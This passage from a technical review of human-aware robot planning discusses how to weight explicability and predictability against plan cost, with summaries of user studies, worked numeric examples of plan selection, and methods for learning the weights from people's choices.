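Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot in a collapsed building, or a rover on Mars, may have little bandwidth for explanations and so do better with explicable plans, which means α should be low. The commander may also be running the whole operation and have no time to hear about every fallen wall. Distance can therefore be a reason to make plans more explicable when it limits communication. With a good connection and a supervisor who has time to read, the robot can rely more on explanation.

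The averages they report for the search task show how the choice depends on α.

| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Value of the objective | Best when α is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | above 0.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α | between about 0.13 and 0.5 |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 | 10.5α | below about 0.13 |

Suppose the planner measures plan cost in minutes. The robot should use its lowest-cost plan if sending and reading a correction counts as less than 2 minutes of the robot's time, and the explicable plan if it counts as more than 7.5 minutes. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the averages come from different problems: 124 cases for the lowest-cost plans, 25 for the balanced ones and 40 for the explicable ones. The thresholds could be quite different on any single map.

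Even so, the explicable plans had almost three times the cost of the lowest-cost plans. In the rover simulations, the planner guided by β lengthened plans by only about 6.5 percent, but it wasn't required to match expectations completely. When full explicability raises plan cost this much and the connection is good, explaining the plan seems the better choice.

Explanation also takes time, though. In one whimsical example, a Mars rover meets a Martian who has been spying on it but knows only its old abilities. Once in position, the rover needs one action to take and send a picture. The Martian expects six, because it expects the rover to collect and report soil and rock samples first. To explain why it can skip the samples, the rover might need to make six corrections to what the Martian believes about it, and the Martian may be impatient.

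A designer can vary α during a mission, for instance by lowering it when the connection gets worse. This is easy because one search covers every value of α, but that search can be slow. On test problems with ten differences between the robot's model and the person's, it took between 53 seconds and about an hour and a half.

### How people used the explanations

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019, final version) describes a study in which 27 people played the outside commander. Each participant saw twelve maps with the robot's route drawn on them and had to judge whether the route was the best available. They knew that the robot's map might differ from theirs. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They also lost 5 for asking for an explanation, so they had a reason to ask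 only when they were unsure.

Participants asked for fewer explanations when the plan was explicable, but they still asked almost a third of the time. When the plan looked suboptimal on their own map, they failed to ask 20 to 25 percent of the time, though they should have. Balanced plans drew about as many requests as the plans that were optimal for the robot. The researchers had expected this, since both kinds look wrong until the robot explains them. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation, but the commander asks for one about as often. MEGA's objective counts the length of the explanation and leaves out the effort of asking for it.

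The comparison between the three kinds of plan rests on two maps and 54 responses. Only 13 of these were to explicable plans, so a third of them is about four requests, and 12 were to balanced plans. Explicable plans plausibly need less explaining, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and 12 responses are too few to establish that people treat balanced plans the same as plans that are optimal for the robot. Participants also seemed to split into a cautious group and a less cautious one, so a value of α that suits one commander may not suit another.

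All of them judged a complete route on a map, so they had no next step to foresee. The study therefore provides no evidence about w_p, though it does support giving weight to explicability or explanation at a distance.

### Telling the supervisor what comes next

Correcting a person's model doesn't make a plan predictable. A commander whose map matches the robot's may still see three equally short routes and not know which one the robot will take. She needs to see the plan itself, and a remote supervisor usually has a screen that could show it.

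With a poor connection, the robot may be able to send only a few of its planned actions. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) proposes a way to choose them. The robot estimates how likely the person thinks each possible plan is, then picks the actions that would most raise the probability the person assigns to the true plan. These tend to be actions that few other plans include.

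In simulated problems where the person was unsure which of four goals the robot had, a robot using the method tended to start by mentioning the actions that directly achieved its goal. Describing the plan backwards was a surprisingly good substitute, and about as informative as the method once the robot had mentioned a tenth of its actions.

Those tests concerned the robot's goal, so they were closer to legibility than to predictability. If the supervisor already knows the goal, the same calculation should favour actions that rule out other ways of reaching it. On the grid with three shortest routes, a robot could remove all doubt before its first move by announcing that it would go right twice, so it wouldn't have to choose its route for the sake of predictability. Such messages allow a lower w_p, as they do at the bench.

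### What live supervisors have to foresee

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 participants each supervise a simulated remote robot on tracks as it explored four tunnel systems. The screen showed the robot's camera feed, a growing 3D map and its planned path. In each mission the robot ran into difficulty, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel, and the participant could step in once by giving it a new point to head for. Until then the robot's run was a recording, so every participant saw the same behaviour.

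To decide when to step in, participants had to predict whether the robot would recover on its own. One waited 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes recovered in that time. Another stepped in and later thought that the robot would probably have corrected itself. People with more experience waited longer than novices and did better. When novices stepped in, the robot did not explore a significantly larger area than it would have alone.

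As with the worker's decisions at the shared tray, a wrong forecast in these decisions leads to a wasted action. But the supervisor needs to foresee whether the robot will recover, more than which task it will do next. Novices evidently couldn't tell this from the planned path on the screen, perhaps because it shows what the robot will do if all goes well. If the robot always responded to an obstacle in the same way, such as by backing up and trying once more, the supervisor might find it easier to judge when to wait.

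Jiang and colleagues didn't vary how predictable the robot was, so their experiment can't show how much predictability would help. Only five participants were experienced. The analysis also seems to treat each person's four missions as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. If it did, people would have much less need to foresee trouble, and a designer could lower w_p further. But a robot can ask only about problems it detects. In one mission, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't, and only a few participants noticed and corrected it.

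### When the signal arrives late

Anticipating the robot is more useful when the signal is delayed, because a supervisor who waits until she sees a mistake may be too late to prevent it. Suppose the picture takes half a second to reach her and her command takes half a second to get back. A robot moving at 1 m/s then travels a metre before her command arrives, plus however far it goes while she decides. To keep it out of a side corridor, she has to know well before the corner that it is going to turn.

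Even short delays affect people who drive robots by hand. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, a 2025 experiment with six levels of delay, people drove more slowly as the delay grew, with the first significant drop in speed between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Accuracy worsened in the same range. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people controlled a robot some 10,000 km away with an average delay of about a second. They found it less responsive than a local robot, but the delay didn't disturb them very much.

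The two results are compatible, since people may tolerate a delay that still slows them down. Neither is much evidence about w_p, though, because the drivers chose the robot's next move themselves. A supervisor of an autonomous robot has to cope with the same delay and also guess what the robot has decided.

w_p should probably be highest when the delay is moderate, because the supervisor can still intervene but may be too late if they wait to see what the robot does. With a much longer delay, they can't intervene in time at all. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody on Earth can react to a rover's next move. People have to approve a whole plan in advance and check the outcome later. The plan has to make sense to them both times, which is a reason for a high w_e, but they never have to respond to a half-finished plan.

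### One operator, several robots

An operator who looks after several robots sees less of each plan. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators of delivery and rescue robots who spend long periods in front of camera feeds. Some monitor the feeds continuously, while others wait for an alert. A badly designed interface can increase their workload and draw their attention to the wrong things.

Predictability could be valuable to operators who monitor continuously. Suppose an operator checks five robots in turn, for ten seconds each. If one stops while she is looking elsewhere, she may not notice for up to 40 seconds. The average delay is 16 seconds, including the times when she is already looking at the robot that stops. If she could foresee which robot was about to need her, she could check that one next.

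This affects w_p through the time lost per wrong guess. If each robot's next step affects six of the operator's decisions an hour, the operator makes thirty such decisions in all, as many as the worker at the shared tray. But each robot's planner should count only its own six. Adding robots raises the weight in any one planner only if divided attention makes a wrong guess about that robot waste more time, as it does here.

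If the system alerts her when she needs to look, she has less to foresee. But when an alert comes, she has to make sense of a situation she hasn't been following, and an action that was reasonable in context may puzzle her. Alerts therefore make w_p less important and w_e more important, unless a good explanation comes with the alert.

The usual measures of predictability are also a poor fit for this operator. The t-predictability of Fisac and colleagues assumes the observer has seen the first t actions, but someone who has just switched screens may have seen none of them. For her, the planner should score how easily she could predict the next step from the robot's current situation alone.

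### People near a remotely supervised robot

A delivery robot may work at a distance from its supervisor but close to pedestrians, who may have to step aside for it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes how service robots rely on human work that the public doesn't see, including supervision. It also cites research that links public attitudes towards delivery robots to features such as predictability. Setting w_p to zero because the operator is remote would ignore the pedestrians near the robot.

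Pedestrians, however, need to predict different things than supervisors do. They want to know which side the robot will pass on, or whether it will stop at the kerb. They don't know its goal and don't care which parcel comes next. How well they can predict its movements depends mostly on the motion planner and on signals such as lights and displays. According to *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers have used online surveys to study how displays can show pedestrians where a robot is going, but research on real pavements is still limited.

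A task planner can help by, for example, choosing a quieter street or avoiding a plan that makes the robot turn round on a crowded pavement. A high w_p for the whole delivery would be a crude way to achieve this, because each pedestrian sees only a few metres of the plan and the supervisor may not benefit at all. The designer could instead penalise moves that would probably surprise people nearby, but only where the robot is likely to meet them.

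## How can a designer set the weights?

A designer can use estimates of lost time to choose starting values for w_e and w_p, but these estimates depend on guesses, such as how often a puzzling action makes a worker stop. The designer can also try other weights to see how much the guesses matter, let people choose between finished plans, replace a weight with a limit, or have the robot predict how a person will respond to each plan. These methods need different information, and a deployment will probably combine them.

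### Sweeping the weights

A weighted sum such as J makes sense only if all its terms use the same unit. The choice between two plans then changes at the point where the extra plan cost of one equals the value of its better scores:

Δcost = w_e · Δθ + w_p · Δβ

The designer can run the planner with a range of weights and record each point where the plan changes. Any weight between two neighbouring points produces the same plan, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

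Persiani and Hellström ran a sweep of this kind for legibility. For each problem, their program generated up to 200 different plans and chose the one with the highest value of

legibility − γ · (plan length)

A high γ favours short plans. The experiments used ten problems from each of nine standard planning domains. The table gives average results for four of the domains when the simulated observer sees every action in full. Each figure is a ratio to the optimal plan, so 1.10 means 10 percent more.

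| Domain | γ = 0: legibility, length | γ = 0.01: legibility, length | γ = 0.1: legibility, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32, 1.10 | 1.26, 1.10 | 1.08, 1.03 |
| Logistics | 3.08, 3.21 | 1.43, 1.17 | 1.06, 1.01 |
| Blocks world | 2.44, 6.24 | 1.24, 2.54 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Grid | 1.03, 1.35 | 1.00, 1.22 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Plans that were 10 percent longer were about a third more legible in the campus problems, but in the grid problems even plans a third longer were barely more legible. In a fifth domain, intrusion detection, the program found no improvement unless the observer missed part of what the robot did.

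The balancing term was needed because some domains allow loops of actions that keep raising legibility. Without it, blocks-world plans were six times the optimal length. But no single value of γ suited every domain. At 0.01, logistics plans became much more legible with little extra length, while blocks-world plans were still two and a half times the optimal length.

The effect of γ also depended on how many plans the program could choose from. When Persiani and Hellström raised that number from 50 to 200 with γ at zero, average plan length rose from 1.36 to 2.09 times the optimum. A designer who tunes a weight with a quick search may therefore get much longer plans once the planner has time to consider more of them.

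The study had no human observers, and its results for legibility may not hold for explicability or predictability. Even so, it gives designers a good reason to test a range of weights on a sample of the jobs the robot will do, rather than copy weights from another task.

### Plans that no weights select

A sweep can miss a good compromise. Suppose three plans have the same cost and the following losses, where a loss is 1 minus the score.

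| Plan | Explicability loss | Predictability loss | Penalty in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | w_p |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6(w_e + w_p) |
| Z | 1 | 0 | w_e |

The smaller of w_e and w_p is never more than half their sum, so either X or Z always has a penalty of at most 0.5(w_e + w_p). Y's penalty is always higher than that, so no weights select it, and a sweep of the weights would go straight from X to Z. But a limit of 0.7 on each loss rules out X and Z and leaves Y.

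(Plan Z could not occur with the label-based scores, because an action without a current label can't count towards β. It could occur if the designer measured predictability by counting completions.)

Whether it is a mistake to reject Y, as the sum does, depends on how harm grows with loss. If both weights are 100 seconds and people lose time in proportion to each loss, X and Z waste 100 seconds each and Y wastes 120, so the planner should reject Y.

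The sum fails when a very poor score does disproportionate harm. For example, a supervisor who can't make sense of anything the robot does may switch it off. A designer can represent this by squaring the losses before weighting them. With both weights at 100, X and Z have a penalty of 100 and Y has a penalty of 72, so the planner selects Y. It would also select Y if it minimised the larger of the two weighted losses.

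Harm can also level off. The worker who waits whenever she would guess wrong more than 40 percent of the time loses nothing more if predictability worsens beyond that point, so squaring the predictability loss would exaggerate the harm to her.

### Letting people choose between plans

A designer can also show people the plans themselves. The Pareto set consists of the plans that the planner can't improve on plan cost, θ or β without making them worse on another of the three. X, Y and Z all belong to the set. A plan that takes longer than another and scores no better on θ or β does not, so the designer can leave it out.

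A sweep misses plans like Y, so the designer needs another way to find the set. One method is to require minimum values of θ and β, search for the lowest-cost plan that meets them, and repeat with other minimums.

People can probably choose which of two robots to work beside more easily than they can say how many seconds explicability is worth. With enough of these choices, a designer can estimate the weights statistically. For example, if people prefer a plan that takes 20 seconds longer but raises β by 0.2, they value a full point of β at 100 seconds or more.

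The weights can depend on who chooses them. A worker bears the interruptions but not the plan cost, so she may choose the clearest plan however slow it is. A production manager may choose the fastest plan however unclear it is. It would be better to show both of them each plan and its effect on the day's output.

People who watch a complete video of the robot carrying out a plan can judge whether its actions make sense, but by the end they know what happened and may overrate how well they could have foreseen it. To test predictability, the designer needs to pause the video before each new task and ask viewers what comes next.

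### Setting limits

Designers often find it easier to decide how much loss they can accept than to choose a weight. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) therefore replaces the weight on explicability with a limit on how much the robot can give up to meet expectations. It criticises the weighted sum in the 2017 paper, on which Zhang was first author, because a single factor has to balance plan cost and explicability, which are on different scales, and because the sum sets no such limit.

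In their example, a robot hands a box to a person who expects it to put the box close to her, next to a cup of water. Knocking the cup over does no harm if it is empty, but if it is full, the water could cause an electric shock. She may not be able to see whether the cup is full, so her expectation is the same in both cases, and a planner with a high w_e might put the box there even if the cup is full.

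Hanni and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to do what seems best for the task, so they look for the behaviour with the highest return (total rewards minus total costs) in the expected model. The planner may consider only behaviour whose return in the robot's own model is at least δ times the best possible, where δ is at most 1. This must hold from every state the robot might be in, so the limit applies throughout the job.

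They suggest choosing δ by looking at extreme cases. In one simulation, a robot walks past a cliff. It never slips, but the observer thinks it might. The best route, along the edge, has a return of 94. The longest detour the robot might reasonably take has a return of 90, and falling off has a far lower return. Setting δ to 90/94, or about 0.957, therefore allows every reasonable detour and rules out falls.

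A percentage can be misleading, though. These returns include 100 points for reaching the goal, and each step subtracts 1, so this δ allows four extra steps. If the goal were worth 1,000 points, the same δ would allow about 42. If the model contains only costs, no plan can meet the limit. For example, if the best return is −10, the limit is 0.957 times that, or −9.57, which is better than the best plan. A designer whose planner minimises plan cost should state the limit directly, for example as at most 40 seconds more than the lowest-cost plan.

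Hanni and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot laying a table. A user wanted a napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water restricted the robot's arm. The optimal behaviour was to leave the napkin by the vase, away from her. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it first moved the vase out of the way. Both plans gave the user what she expected, but a designer might prefer a robot that doesn't pick up a vase of water, and couldn't tell from the value 0.80 that this one would.

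The method treats behaviour as safe if its expected return is high enough, so it can accept a small chance of a serious accident. A 1 percent chance of an accident with a 300-point penalty lowers the expected return by only 3 points, which is within the limit in the cliff example. Serious accidents need a separate limit, in addition to the robot's safety functions.

Even with a limit, many options can remain. In a simulated cave where the robot collects gold and avoids a monster, the Pareto set contained one behaviour when δ was 0.95, 25 when it was 0.93, and 197 when it was 0.90. The set grows because one behaviour may match expectations better than another from some starting states and worse from others. Since 197 options are too many to compare by hand, the researchers picked the one that kept the robot farthest from the monster on average. Finding the whole set took 42 minutes, while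 a method that finds only one member took about 12 seconds.

Limits have two drawbacks that weights don't. First, there may be no plan that meets every limit, so the designer has to decide in advance which limit the planner should relax. Second, a plan gets no credit for doing better than a limit requires. If predictability loss is limited to 0.7, a plan with a loss of 0.1 counts the same as one with a loss of 0.69. It therefore seems best to use limits to exclude unacceptable plans and a weighted sum to choose among the rest.

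### Planning for what the observer believes

None of these methods accounts for what a person does with the information a clear plan provides. A robot could in principle predict the person's response and choose the plan with the best joint result, so it would be predictable only when that improves the result.

Miura and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* takes a step in this direction by introducing the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward for each step. Solving it produces a policy, which specifies what to do in every state. In an OAMDP, the reward can also depend on what an observer probably believes about the robot, so the designer must supply a model of how the observer's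 beliefs change as the robot acts and a rule for which beliefs are desirable.

For example, a self-driving car may save time by approaching a crossing fast and braking late, but a pedestrian may feel unsafe. If the reward includes the pedestrian's belief that the car will stop, the car slows down earlier.

A designer can make a robot legible by rewarding it when an observer believes it is pursuing its true goal, and explicable by penalising it when the observer believes it is acting at random. When Miura and Zilberstein rewarded only legibility, a simulated robot made a wide detour to show which of two goals it was not heading for. The detour was smaller when they added explicability.

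*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Lemonnier and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to predictability by penalising the robot for an observer's wrong guesses about its next action. Because each guess depends only on where the robot is now, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to solve than a general OAMDP.

They tested the result on people, using seven mazes and three robots. The first robot took a shortest route and broke ties at random. The second also took a shortest route but broke ties by a fixed order of preference within each maze, such as up before right, which could change between mazes. The third planned to be predictable. Participants pressed an arrow key to predict each move. The table shows total errors over all the mazes for the 19 people in the analysis.

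| Robot | Errors the model predicted | Errors people made | Average time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice between shortest routes | 28.5 | 30.5 | 499 ms |
| Fixed preference between shortest routes | 24.0 | 16.4 | 400 ms |
| Planned to be predictable | 13.8 | 9.7 | 335 ms |

The predictable robot took two extra steps in two of the mazes and none in the other five. In the largest maze, people made 10.1 errors with the fixed-preference robot and 2.3 with the predictable one, so each extra step prevented about four errors. In one of the small mazes, people made 1.1 errors with either robot, so the two extra steps prevented none. The planner took both detours because its reward didn't include path length. If the reward had weighted a step the same as an error, the planner would have taken the detour only in the largest maze.

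The fixed preference is perhaps the more useful finding, because it requires no trade-off. On the five simplest mazes, people made slightly fewer errors with the fixed-preference robot than with the predictable one, since they quickly learned its order. A designer can make any planner break ties the same way every time before choosing a value for w_p.

The experiment also suggests that the harm from an unexpected move extends beyond one wrong guess. People often planned several predictions ahead, so after an unexpected move they were slower and tended to get the next prediction wrong too. If workers do the same, the loss per wrong guess should include the errors that follow.

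Lepers and colleagues also show why a designer needs to include a plan cost as well as w_p. Suppose an action has a 10 percent chance of getting the robot to its goal each time it tries, and otherwise leaves it where it is. An observer predicting the robot's next position should always guess that it will stay put. That guess will eventually be wrong if the robot keeps trying, so the most predictable robot is one that does nothing.

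### Planning for what the person does

An OAMDP scores beliefs, so the designer still has to decide how much a correct belief is worth. The designer can do without this weight only if the planner also predicts what the person will do and how that affects the job. In *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork*, Lo, Short and Thomaz describe a robot that models its partner's knowledge and behaviour, and reveals information according to how much it benefits the team.

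Suppose a robot arm can do its next tasks in an obvious order that takes 5 seconds longer than the fastest order. The worker is about to choose a part, and the obvious order would cut her chance of wrongly guessing the arm's next task from 50 to 10 percent. If a wrong guess wastes 20 seconds, the obvious order saves 8 seconds on average, which is more than the 5 it adds, so the arm should use it. If she has just gone on a break, the obvious order saves nothing, and the arm should use the fastest one. A planner that minimises the time to finish the job makes both choices without a weight w_p.

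This is the most accurate method if the model of the worker is right, but it is also the most demanding. Miura and Zilberstein point out that planning for two agents at once is notoriously hard to compute and requires a model of how their actions combine. They developed the OAMDP as a simpler substitute for cases where the two agents interact only in limited ways. Minimising the job's total time would also ignore anything the model leaves out, such as a worker's unease.

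The approach seems most promising for short, repetitive jobs where a person can respond in only a few ways. For a supervisor who might respond to an alert in many different ways, a weight or a limit is more realistic.

### Robots run by learned policies

Many robots run a learned policy, such as a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, so they have no list of plans to score. The designer then has to influence the training or give the policy an extra input.

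Shi and colleagues added such an input for reaching movements. They generated many curved paths to a target, scored each one by how clearly its early points favoured that target over another, and ranked the paths from −1, the most ambiguous, to 1, the most legible. They trained a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into an output, to generate a path for any requested rank. A second diffusion model turned the path into arm movements. An operator could change how strongly the robot shows its intent without retraining it. An earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, learned from demonstrations but was designed to produce only the most legible movement.

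In simulation, the arm always reached its target, and its paths became steadily more legible as the setting rose. At the highest setting, it did about as well as Legibility Diffuser. Shi and colleagues did not test the arm with people, so we don't know whether people would notice the difference between settings of 0.4 and 0.6, for example.

The settings are ranks, so they are hard to relate to a weight. A setting of 0.5 is meant to produce a path more legible than three quarters of the training paths. It doesn't specify how much longer the path will be or how much sooner a person will recognise the target, and the same setting would produce a different movement with different training paths. A setting of 0 is the middle rank, which need not be the most direct path, although the paper describes it as the most predictable setting. A designer would have to measure reach time and recognition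 time at several settings, then choose between them as they would between plans.

The setting also controls legibility, not the choice or order of tasks. For explicability, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) extended the idea of limits to learned policies in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*. The robot learns to behave as explicably as possible while keeping its task performance above one limit and its safety cost below another. Separate limits prevent rare accidents from being hidden in a single return. They also tested the method on a real robot arm.

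Limits are particularly convenient when the robot learns its policy, because changing a weight usually requires retraining. Trying ten weights takes a planner minutes but could take a learning system days.

### A procedure for two deployments

The methods fit together as follows:

1. Set limits on anything unacceptable, such as a job that takes too long.
2. Have the planner generate many different plans for a sample of real jobs, and keep the Pareto set.
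3. Estimate w_e and w_p from expected losses, in the same unit as plan cost.
4. Find the range of each weight over which the chosen plan stays the same.
5. If an estimate is close to the end of its range, measure the loss or let the people affected compare the plans on either side.

In an example with invented numbers, a worker and a robot arm in an assembly cell build a pump every ten minutes. The line needs one at least every 640 seconds. The worker makes five decisions per pump that depend on the arm's next task and loses 20 seconds on each wrong guess, so w_p is 100 seconds. Interruptions give a w_e of 60 seconds.

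| Plan | Plan cost | θ | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 s | 0.80 | 0.50 | 662 |
| 2 | 615 s | 0.95 | 0.55 | 663 |
| 3 | 620 s | 0.90 | 0.80 | 646 |
| 4 | 660 s | 0.95 | 0.90 | 673 |

Plan 4 is over the limit, and Plan 3 has the lowest J. Plan 3 stays the best choice for any w_p above about 47 seconds and for any w_e below 400. The designer therefore doesn't need a better estimate of w_e, and w_p could be half the estimate without changing the choice of plan.

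The designer should check the scores more carefully than the weights. If the worker waits 8 seconds whenever guessing isn't worthwhile, Plan 1 wastes 40 seconds of her time instead of 50, and its J falls to 652. If Plan 3's true β is 0.7 instead of 0.8, its J rises to 656, and Plan 1 becomes the better choice. So before installing Plan 3, the designer should show the worker a video of each plan, pause it at each of her five decisions, and count how often she correctly predicts the arm's next move.

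Another example is a robot that spends an hour inspecting valves at a remote pumping station. Its battery limits each round to 3,900 seconds. A supervisor makes two decisions per round that depend on the robot's next step and loses a minute on each wrong guess, so w_p is 120 seconds. She also reviews a log of 200 actions. If she investigates one in fifty of the puzzling ones, for five minutes each, w_e is 1,200 seconds.

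| Route | Plan cost | θ | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 s | 0.85 | 0.60 | 3,828 |
| 2 | 3,690 s | 0.95 | 0.65 | 3,792 |
| 3 | 3,780 s | 0.93 | 0.90 | 3,876 |

Route 2 is best. The designer would have to raise w_p to about 456 seconds, nearly four times the estimate, before the more predictable Route 3 became worthwhile. The estimate of w_e matters more, because Route 1 is better if w_e is below 840, which could easily happen. If the robot logged a short reason for each detour, and this prevented two thirds of the investigations, w_e would fall to 400 and the robot could save 90 seconds a round by taking Route 1.

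The designer also needs to check what the supervisor can see. In their 2025 paper on observers with a partial view, Lepers and colleagues simulated a maze in which the observer could see only three cells. When the robot was rewarded only for predictability, it stayed out of sight in a corridor and never finished. The observer thought it was somewhere else but kept predicting its next action correctly. When the researchers added a penalty for each step, the robot went to the goal through a visible cell, so the observer could tell early which route it had taken. At the pumping station, a route that passes a fixed camera near the start could help the supervisor in the same way, so the designer should include one among the candidates.

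## Can the weights be learned from people?

A robot can learn from people's judgements both what they expect it to do, which determines θ and β, and how much extra plan cost they would accept to have those expectations met, which determines w_e and w_p. In most published work on explicable planning, the robot learns the expectations and the designer sets the weights. Methods for learning the weights come mainly from research on robot motion, and researchers have often tested them on simulated people.

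### Learning what people expect

The labelling method learns scores from plans that people have labelled, without a model of what those people believe. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) assumed instead that the robot already has an estimate of the expected model. Their planner finds the plan the person expects and measures how far the robot's plan is from it. People's ratings then determine how much each kind of difference matters.

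The distance between two plans can be measured in three ways. Action distance ignores order and is 1 minus the fraction of the plans' distinct actions that appear in both. If two plans contain five distinct actions between them and share three, it is 0.4. Causal link distance applies the same calculation to links in which one action produces something the next one needs. State distance compares, step by step, the states that the two plans pass through.

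One of their examples shows why a single distance isn't enough. People expect a self-driving car to switch on its indicator and then edge into the next lane. If it does these in the reverse order, the action distance is 0, because both plans contain the same actions. But the states differ from the first step, so the state distance is above 0.

Twenty licensed drivers provided the training data by watching a simulated car and marking each of its actions as explicable or not. This gave 159 ratings of 40 plans. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 54 percent for a linear model. In a second study, with a delivery robot, the forest had only 40 training samples and accounted for 75 percent.

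These figures may be too optimistic, because the paper doesn't report separate figures for plans the model hadn't seen. A test on 13 new driving problems is more convincing. Ten people rated the planner's explicable plan higher on average than the lowest-cost plan in every problem, and the explicable plan cost more in seven of them.

A few dozen plans were enough because the expected model already supplied much of the information. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) describes a program that starts with less information. It estimates which object an observer thinks a robot arm is reaching for, a question of legibility. A neural network scores each point on the arm's path for each object, and the program converts the totals into probabilities. In principle, training could adjust the network until these probabilities match the share of people who guess each object.

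In practice, SLOT-V's training answers came from four existing legibility formulas, and no people took part. SLOT-V imitated the formulas with 88 to 100 percent accuracy on new test movements. It needed about 10,000 examples to reach even 80 percent on one formula, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label by hand.

Neither method learns a weight. Kulkarni and colleagues define an explicable plan as one that minimises plan cost plus distance, which gives distance a weight of 1 whatever units the cost is in. Knowing that a passenger finds three quarters of a car's actions explicable doesn't tell us whether she would accept arriving two minutes later to understand the rest.

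### Learning how much people care

To learn a weight, the designer can show someone two plans and ask which she would rather work with. In the earlier example with w_e at 10, J was 12.5 + 0.6w_p for plan B and 14.5 + 0.2w_p for plan C. If she always chose the plan with the lower J, choosing C would prove that her w_p was above 5. Real choices are less consistent, so most methods use a logistic model:

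P(she chooses C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(J_B − J_C)))

Here k reflects how consistently she chooses the plan with the lower J. If k is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never chooses the plan with the higher J.

Suppose the designer thinks that her w_p is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and sets k to 1. After each choice, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by the chance of that choice given that value, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

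| | If w_p = 0 | If w_p = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| J of plan B | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| J of plan C | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Chance that she chooses C | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Probability of this w_p at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after she chooses C once | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Probability after she chooses C twice | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The number of answers needed depends heavily on k. If k were 0.25, she would have to choose C eight times in a row, rather than twice, before the probability reached 0.98. The calculation also assumes that each answer is independent. Someone who sees the same two plans again may just repeat her first answer, so the second question should use a different pair with a similar trade-off.

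The designer also can't tell high weights apart by offering only B and C. Someone with a w_p of 40 would almost certainly choose C, but so would most people with a w_p of 10. To distinguish them, the designer could offer a plan that takes ten minutes longer and raises β by 0.4, which is worthwhile only if w_p is above 25.

If w_e is also unknown, the choice of C suggests only that 0.4w_p is greater than 1 + 0.1w_e. A low w_e and a moderate w_p would explain the choice as well as high values of both. The designer needs other pairs in which θ and β change by different amounts.

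*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of pairs. Its program tracks which weights are still plausible, finds the best path for each of several very different weights, and shows the person the two paths whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. It can also change the imagined surroundings, such as by replacing grass with gravel, so that different weights lead to visibly different paths.

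In the study, 25 people answered six questions for each of two tasks. In one, a robot arm carried a cup across a cluttered table, and in the other, a delivery robot chose a route through streets. The median correlation between the learned and true values was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the streets. With a method that only tested its current best guess, the medians were 0.51 and 0.38. People also found CRED's questions less tiring.

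However, Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer that the arm avoid passing over electronics and that the delivery robot avoid asphalt. This gave the researchers a known preference to compare the program's answer with, but the study therefore tested whether the program can recover a preference from people following instructions, not whether people have stable preferences of their own.

Six questions were enough because the program had only four or five weights to learn, and the quantities they applied to were already defined. Methods that have to learn more from people's choices need far more choices. *PAWS* (2026) reports that for each task, such as opening a door, ten people each compared 50 pairs of video clips, for a total of 500 comparisons. Learning w_e and w_p is closer to the six-question case if the planner can already estimate θ and β.

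### Letting the weights depend on the situation

A robot that learned a single w_p from a worker's choices at the shared tray would apply it to every other job. The weight could instead depend on where the person is and what they are doing. Zhang and colleagues suggested giving the labelling model the same information. This would change the scores, since an odd detour may puzzle someone in the robot's way more than someone across the room.

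Distance is easy to measure, but the number of decisions that depend on the robot is probably a better guide to w_p. A designer could assume that

w_p = w_0 + L · n

where n is the number of such decisions during the job, and learn w_0 and L from choices about jobs with different values of n. Suppose the choices imply a w_p of 20 seconds when no decisions depend on the robot and 140 seconds when six do. Then w_0 is 20 seconds and L is also 20 seconds. The designer can compare L with the time that people actually lose on a wrong guess.

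The value of w_0 is how much people would give up for predictability when they don't need to act on it, perhaps because an unpredictable robot makes them tense. This bears on the 2017 remark because, if w_0 is large, predictability would matter at a distance even for someone who never has to intervene.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) distinguish what a person values from how much it matters at the moment. A cook may always value safety over speed, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. They first ask the person about one feature at a time, such as in which of two scenes the robot keeps a better distance from the stove. They then ask which scenes the person prefers overall.

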